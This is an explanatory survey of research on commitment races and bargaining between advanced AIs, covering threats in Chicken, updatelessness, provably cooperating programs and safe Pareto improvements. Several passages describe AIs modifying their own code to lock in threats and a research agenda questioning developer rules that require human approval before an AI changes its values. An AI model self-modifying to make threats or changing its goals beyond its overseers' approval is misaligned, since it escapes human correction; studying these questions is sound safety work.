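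Whether this works depends on how many victims he has. With the payoffs above, he gets 6 from each victim who surrenders and 1 from each who defects. Nuking a rock lowers his payoff by 101, so it is worthwhile if it stops at least 21 others from becoming rocks. Someone with only one potential victim has no such reason to nuke a rock, and neither does someone whose victims would all refuse anyway. Yudkowsky's exception for opponents who accept losses to punish particular decision procedures seems to cover this case, but anyone who gains from having many frightened victims may be such an opponent. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore safest for an agent whose fellow victims also follow it.

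### Whether capable agents will avoid these conflicts

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that it doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's policy that sufficiently intelligent agents will see that threats don't pay and so rarely carry them out against each other. He expects that advanced AIs will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks people infer this too confidently from a few decision-theoretic arguments.

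Conflict is always wasteful, since both sides could have agreed to the same result without the damage. But agents choose their strategies before they know everything about each other. One agent might think the other is bluffing about its strength, or might demand nearly everything because it expects the other to give way. Such a gamble can be reasonable given the agent's beliefs, even if it ends badly. DiGiovanni thinks extreme demands will be less common than fair ones because they are riskier, but that some agents may have preferences or beliefs that make the risk worth taking.

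He also thinks people are too quick to generalise from the prisoner's dilemma. There, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to make their cooperation depend on each other's. In Chicken or the ultimatum game, the players prefer different efficient outcomes, and being smarter doesn't obviously make either willing to accept the other's favourite.

DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for the advice to demand a fair share and to reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. The policy would solve the problem if nearly every capable agent adopted it, or if opponents always chose their best reply to it, but he doubts that either condition would hold.

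Agents might all adopt the policy if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as determining what the others choose. However, two agents that follow the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence or take different shortcuts. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and the best way to bargain depends on which opponents an agent expects to meet. They may also face important negotiations before they can reason perfectly, especially if they are in a hurry to commit.

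DiGiovanni points out that an agent using the Fair Policy doesn't choose its own policy as a best reply to its opponent's. It ignores what the opponent has committed to so that the opponent can't exploit it. The opponent may reason similarly, and make a large demand unconditionally because it thinks many agents will comply. The calculation with doves supports his point, since a small share of agents who always yield can make an extreme demand profitable even when all the others follow Yudkowsky's formula.

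An earlier proposal by Yudkowsky lets agents with different ideas of fairness compromise. An agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. It then lists fallback outcomes that are worse for both, but especially for itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The other agent does the same, and they can meet in the middle unless their ideas of fairness are too far apart. Neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

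DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both sides have agreed to the procedure, but not that both will agree. He imagines two AIs, Clippy and Friendly, bargaining with each other. Clippy doesn't mind conflict much, and expects Friendly to back down if there is no procedure. If Clippy agrees to take part, Friendly will know that the worst conflict is no longer possible and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

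One commenter replied that agents might have other reasons to make moderate demands. They might read an opponent's code and see that it will refuse a large demand, or conclude from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that these possibilities were important, but said that an agent that can see its opponent has committed to a large demand has the same reason to make a compatible one. If some agents have already made such commitments, insisting on fair terms with everyone is risky too.

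Agents that threaten and agents that refuse may not be in symmetrical positions. Another forum contributor noted that potential victims could cooperate with each other, which might favour the agents that refuse, but that other asymmetries could favour the ones that threaten. An agent that sees a commitment before making its own is also in a different position from one that has to guess. If both agents have to choose without seeing the other's choice, two refusal policies can conflict.

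The same commenter argued that causal agents would commit to behaving like followers of logical decision theory, or else lose resources to agents that did. DiGiovanni replied that natural selection or training would favour commitments that make others treat an agent better. Those pressures wouldn't necessarily favour a fair demand if the opponent can't see it before choosing its own and the agent's beliefs and values make a larger demand look better.

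The commenter also asked why people couldn't leave these problems to future AIs, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni thinks people can leave some of them, but that early AIs might have to bargain before they have thought much about commitment, and that skill at other kinds of problems might not carry over to these. Human developers could also build in a bad bargaining policy before the AIs can find a better one. For example, he would advise developers not to "just train the Fair Policy with no other robustness measures".

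## When both sides commit, and commitments that depend on the other's

In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, each side signs a final offer before the other's arrives, so both lose a deal that either could have won against someone slower. Agents are in a commitment race when each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that such races can lead capable agents into disasters that none of them wanted.

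His argument concerns agents that he calls consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word. They choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about, even if someone arranged them maliciously. The driver who swerves once the wheel is gone is an example. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Consequentialists are bullies. They will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate.
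2. They are also cowards. They respond to the incentives they face, so they give in to credible threats unless this would hurt their reputations too much.
3. Reputation is usually enough to stop them giving in. A consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying later. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or reputation counts for too little.
4. In those cases, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.
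5. Each agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit before it has learned or thought very much.
6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can make incompatible commitments, which they then have to carry out.

Steps 1 and 2 follow almost directly from the definition. Step 5 is more doubtful, because an agent also has a reason to wait until it knows enough to choose well. Kokotajlo accepts this, but expects agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let a pot of money grow. Both gain if it grows, but each does better by stopping just before the other does.

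"Sooner" here refers more to logical order than to clock time. At each point in its thinking, a consequentialist yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. Kokotajlo says becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early.

In one of his examples, two AIs think about commitment races for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

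Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain. Nash's picks the outcome with the highest product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that A and B have 100 units of energy to divide, and get nothing if they fight. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50:

| Definition of fairness | A gets | B gets |
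|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky while B follows Nash, they demand 116.7 units between them, and each thinks the other is a bully. If they swap definitions, they demand only 83.3 and have no conflict. Conflict is more likely if agents tend to adopt whichever definition favours them.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks they might be, even though threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He argues that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. He also points out that people do fight and threaten each other, especially where there is no government.

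### The gamble in Chicken

Suppose a driver can throw away her steering wheel before the contest, but can't see whether the other driver has already thrown away his. She thinks he has done so with probability q. If neither has, both will swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, where a crash costs each driver 10, she faces this choice:

| | He is bound | He isn't bound | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
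| She binds herself | −10 | 1 | 1 − 11q |
| She keeps her wheel | −1 | 0 | −q |

Binding herself is better if 1 − 11q is more than −q, which is true when q is below 1/10.

If both drivers understand this, neither can count on the other to hold back. Choosing whether to bind is then a game of Chicken with the same payoffs, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver again expects −0.1. Both would have got 0 if neither had been able to bind. The power to commit helps a driver who is the only one with it, but here it leaves each of them 0.1 worse off.

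She could avoid the crash by waiting to see whether he is bound, but then he could exploit her caution by binding himself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a similar case in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each takes a while to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

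### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky objected that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when an opponent appears committed. Under his policy, an agent accepts unfair offers only some of the time, so demanding $6 out of $10 earns the other side no more on average than a fair demand, however early it commits. He had invented TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would be stuck defecting against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he suggested having the same doubts about commitment races.

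In Chicken, a bound driver's expected payoff is just under 0 against an unbound driver who follows this policy and −10 against another bound driver, so a driver never gains by binding itself.

This result depends on how many unbound drivers follow the policy. Suppose a share y of them always swerve and the rest do as Yudkowsky suggests. A driver who would otherwise always swerve gains by binding if

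(1 − q)y − 10q > −q, or q < y/(9 + y).

If all of the unbound drivers always swerve, this gives the original threshold of 10%. If half do, the threshold is about 5%, and if a tenth do, it is about 1%. Yudkowsky's policy therefore weakens the incentive to race before everyone has adopted it, but some incentive remains until almost everyone has.

Kokotajlo replied that agents following such a policy aren't consequentialists in his sense, and agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He was less confident about the AIs that people will actually build. Experts asked today what rationality is would offer CDT, EDT or best replies in a Nash equilibrium, all of which are consequentialist. Consequentialist reasoning also works well for an agent on its own. By the time an AI could change its decision procedure, it might already be thinking about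 commitment races and be in one.

Wei Dai doubted that there was a good solution even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He suggested that the solution might be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, or some messy mixture of racing and cooperating. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties that a solution should have, without a way to derive one.

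In a later reply, Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic. Aggressive commitments are useful only against opponents who yield, and he expects many agents to have evolved or learned defences against exploitation. He also thinks an agent could postpone the problem by resolving not to think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good bargaining strategy. Dai was less hopeful, because people often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from people might do the same.

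### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry. It would mainly need to commit before it simulates another agent and reads that agent's commitment. Until then it could think for as long as it liked, provided that it didn't use so much computing power that others couldn't follow its reasoning. If both sides commit before reading each other's commitments, neither can exploit the other's decision to yield.

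The agents might still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes graded penalties. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

If both demand D per cent under this rule, each keeps

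200 − 3D

per cent, as long as this isn't negative. Two agents that each demand 60% keep 20%, and at about 67% they keep nothing. An agent that demands 70% from one that demands 51% ends up with 28%, while the other gets 9%. Without the additional penalty, it could have demanded 70% at no cost to itself, since it would still have got 49% and might have met someone who asked for only 30%.

In a note added to the post on 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine another accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. In a second note, on 16 April, he reported a potentially fatal flaw.

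The flaw is that an agent would have a reason to make an exception and yield to opponents who turned themselves into rocks with ultimatums without knowing about the exception. Yielding to them avoids a fight, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because these opponents didn't know the agent would yield. But if agents generally make this exception, becoming a rock without knowing about it is a winning move, and the race may return.

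A commenter replied, much as forum users had about boulders, that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. The author thought this might be right, since even a simple agent might imagine parts of a complex agent's reasoning and be influenced by them. He no longer claimed that such influence was easy to resist, but he still thought the penalties might keep a small overlap between demands from causing a disaster.

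### Why updatelessness doesn't end the race

Soto's 2024 post on updatelessness explains why an agent that follows the best policy by its prior beliefs can end up in a crash, even though such an agent might seem to have no reason to race to commit first.

A driver who lets her move depend on the other driver's gives him control over it, as the predictor in the demand game does. Just thinking about his incentives could make her move depend on his, so she might commit before she thinks any further. But she has to decide whether to do that using the vague beliefs she has now.

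If her prior gives the other driver a 5% chance of being bound, going straight whatever she learns has an expected payoff of 0.45, compared with −0.05 for a policy of swerving when he is bound. If he has the same beliefs about her, they both adopt the stubborn policy and crash. Each driver has chosen the best policy given their prior, and neither will change it on learning about the other. Two drivers who had kept their steering wheels and waited to see what happened would have avoided the crash.

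She might try learning everything and then deciding what to use. Soto answers that her way of deciding would then depend on everything she had learned, so the other driver could still exploit it. If it didn't depend on what she had learned, she would be back to ignoring the information.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as a fear of learning things. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and said his description of frightened agents was partly a caricature. But the agent still has to decide, using only its prior, which actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

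He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A more capable agent can more easily beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, better reasoning could help agents coordinate, but also help each one find new ways to get a little more than its share.

Another participant suggested updating on calculations but not on observations, so that an agent would never be worse off for thinking clearly. Soto said he would do this if he were very sure that all the other agents would too. But some of them might expect to gain by committing before they calculate, and then the agent that calculates yields to them.

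### Commitments that allow for new ideas

An agent that commits early may not have thought of a possibility that turns out to matter. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study what the agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility.

In their version of Chicken, a predictor moves first after foreseeing Alice's policy perfectly. If she would go straight whatever he does, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he goes straight, he goes straight and she gets −1. There may also be a "crazy" predictor who always goes straight, and a crash costs her 10. If she thinks the predictor is crazy with probability c, the stubborn policy is worth −10c and the yielding one −1, so she should yield if c is above 1/10. (This is the same number as in the earlier gamble, but the payoffs and the order of moves are different.)

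Now suppose Alice adopts the stubborn policy without having thought of crazy predictors, and thinks of them only after the predictor goes straight. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her policy as though the idea had never occurred to her. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start had she known of this possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If that prior gives the two kinds of predictor equal chances, going straight has an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

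LessWrong's wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this as a way of allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Alice only adds a possibility that was missing from her prior, without concluding from the predictor's move that he is probably crazy.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, he goes straight, and she gets −1 when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She could protect herself by keeping her old policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into crazy predictors even when they are likely under her revised prior. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both avoid this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the revised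 prior. Soto thinks open-minded agents still face the trade-off between learning and bargaining power, but that the approach may help identify commitments that look fairly safe given what people know today.

### Programs that cooperate with each other

A driver who throws away her steering wheel commits to a single move, but an agent with readable code can commit to a move that depends on what the other party has committed to.

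Suppose two players of Dai's prisoner's dilemma each submit a program, and each program reads the other's before choosing. Howard and McAfee both described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later noted that it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to submit this program, because a player who switched to any other would get at most 1 instead of 5. Researchers call this a program equilibrium.

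Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that it is brittle, because two versions with slightly different code would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

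Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, it might seem that each could wait for the other and both would defect. Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates" and B for "the second program cooperates", and write □A for "there is a proof of A". The proof goes like this:

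1. By the way the programs work, □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove □S → S for some statement S, they also prove S.
4. The axioms therefore prove "A and B", so both programs find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same code, or even to use exactly the same axioms. Programs that can check only proofs up to some length also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

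FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 5 when it could have got 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with a program that always cooperates.

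| Program | What it requires before it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The opponent has exactly the same code |
| FairBot | The opponent provably cooperates with FairBot |
| PrudentBot | The opponent provably cooperates with PrudentBot and provably defects against a constant defector |

All three require assurance that the opponent will run the code they have read. FairBot and PrudentBot must also be able to prove things about that code, so they defect against an opponent that would cooperate but is too complicated to analyse.

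### Why the contest returns

Conditional commitments can achieve much more than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz, and later Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010), proved folk theorems for games with such commitments. These show that, with suitable conditional commitments, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself.

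In Chicken, a driver can guarantee herself −1 by swerving. The theorem therefore allows every split of a total payoff of 0, from 1 for her and −1 for him to the reverse. The drivers could toss a fair or biased coin to decide who swerves.

Suppose her program goes straight unless his accepts a lottery in which she wins 60% of the time, which is worth 0.2 to her and −0.2 to him. His program goes straight unless hers accepts a lottery in which he wins 60% of the time. Neither condition is met, so both go straight and crash. Either driver would have been far better off accepting the other's lottery, but a driver known to accept any lottery would be offered only bad ones.

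The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same reasoning to the two AIs that each want 60%. Each could commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But it might prefer an unconditional commitment, reasoning that if others can see it will withdraw, they will exploit this by demanding more.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe the difficulty in terms of what players expect without an agreement. If both drivers expect to go straight while the other swerves, neither will see a fair coin toss as an improvement. Even a driver who doesn't expect to win has a reason to say that she does.

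### Time to withdraw

Under a proposal called Boomerang, agents would register their commitments with a shared institution, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent that made it could cancel it before then.

In his example the delay is one minute. One second after the race starts, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, without having seen her commitment. Before their minutes are up, each sends the institution a final decision on whether to cancel, scrambled so that nobody can read it until the sender reveals it. Bob's decision may depend on Alice's because his commitment takes effect later, but hers may not depend on his. He decides to cancel if she doesn't. She doesn't cancel, so his commitment is cancelled and he swerves.

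Hiding the final decisions keeps anyone from winning a new race to finalise first. Alice would gain an advantage if she could prove early that she wouldn't cancel, so if anyone learns her decision too soon, the rules let them cancel her commitment.

The delay also gives them time to find an outcome they both prefer. Suppose that if Bob swerves, Alice gets 10 and he gets −20. During the minute, Bob offers to publicly declare Alice the braver driver and to pay her 1, provided they both stop. This would give her 11 and him −1. Alice can't safely cancel her commitment unless she knows Bob will keep his word, so another rule lets Bob allow her decision to depend on his later one.

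The protocol doesn't force Bob to yield. He could go straight anyway to try to frighten Alice, or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. But both of them now know who committed first, and only Bob can wait for the other's decision, so the obvious way to settle the matter is for Bob to yield. They still race to commit first, but losing that race no longer has to end in a crash.

The protocol's author thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use it. The protocol fails if agents can make equally credible commitments elsewhere, or pay a trusted third party to vouch for their final decisions. It also can't help agents that commit by reasoning about each other from a distance and share no institution.

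### Making a clash less costly

Agents who can't agree on who should yield might still agree to make a crash less damaging, but this also makes drivers bolder and can leave both worse off. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −4 instead of −10, binding would be the better choice whenever q was below 1/4. In the symmetrical equilibrium, they would crash one time in sixteen and each would have an expected payoff of −0.25, which is worse than the −0.1 they expected with the more serious crash.

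A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. It is a change to the game, or to the way agents bargain, that leaves everyone at least as well off however they would have played originally, and makes at least one possible outcome better for someone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains why this is useful with the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better choice may depend on how Alice and Bob would have played, but a safe improvement can be chosen without knowing that.

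Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in a game of Chicken where the second player has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so nobody expects a concession. Before playing, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that they will then act according to what they have both written:

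| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. No payoff has fallen, and the players' incentives are unchanged. In both versions, a player should dare only if the other dares less than one time in six. A player who expected to get 5 by daring still expects 5, and if both are stubborn, each loses 2 instead of 9.

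The agreement therefore requires them to play the new game as they would have played the old one, not to decide who would have won. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that players will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and neither has an option that is always worse than another. The assumption is reasonable for agents that care only about their payoffs, since adding a constant to a player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best. It is less safe for people, who might be more willing to dare once they see that the worst outcome is only −2.

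Not every game has a safe improvement of this kind. In ordinary Chicken with a crash at −10, the drivers' payoffs total 0 in each of the three outcomes without a crash, and no outcome has a higher total. Even if the drivers can pay each other, no agreement can make one of these outcomes better for one driver without making it worse for the other, so a safe improvement has to leave all three unchanged. If it also keeps the incentives the same, the crash has to stay at −10. In the game with concessions, the players can do better because they have an option that produces a total of 8 and that they would never have used.

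Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the players create a financial contract whose value depends on what they write, and sell it to an outsider. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The buyer would need some idea of how the players are likely to play, but the players wouldn't have to agree on it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that committing to destroy some of one's own gains can make a safe improvement possible, because an outcome that helps one player may otherwise help the other too much and change the incentives.

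### Surrogate goals and renegotiation

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two ways in which AIs might use safe Pareto improvements. The first is to adopt a surrogate goal, which gives others something less harmful to threaten. Suppose the Countess came to care as much about a worthless portrait as about her secret, and that burning it would leave the Baron worse off by 99, compared with 100 for revealing the affair. He would rather threaten to burn the portrait, and she would be just as likely to pay. If she refused, he would burn it, and by her original values she would have lost nothing.

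The Baron's loss from burning the portrait has to stay nearly the same. If he loses 99, blackmail is profitable when she refuses less than 9.2% of the time, compared with 9.1% originally. If he lost nothing, he would gain by threatening her whenever there was any chance she would pay.

The other method is renegotiation, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops for agents that submit programs. Each program first bargains as it otherwise would. If this leads to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. In the agenda's example, two AIs negotiating over a successor's values make incompatible demands of 50% and 80%. By default, one of them would set off a doomsday device, but after renegotiation they still fight for control without using such devices.

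Renegotiation makes conflict less harmful without changing the other outcomes, so it could encourage agents to demand more, as a milder crash does in Chicken. In its agenda, the Center therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't give the other side a reason to raise its demands. In the example, the AIs would have demanded 50% and 80% whether or not the other was willing to renegotiate. But an AI might have chosen a high demand because it expected renegotiation to be available. This is harder to rule out, and the Center hasn't settled whether agents would need to do so.

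Agents may also disagree about which improvement they want, since one might prefer a fight without doomsday devices and another might prefer to divide the resource. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part in the same improvement and end up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. The Center wants to know how far those conditions can be relaxed.

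The agenda predicts that advanced AIs will use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that the AIs or their developers might rule these out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes testing whether current models endorse commitments with this effect, studying which early decisions could remove the option or the incentive to use it, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants. It reports that current models have so far been mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of context.

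The agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If an AI makes its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal afterwards, it then has less to lose when those demands lead to conflict, and others may refuse to go along.
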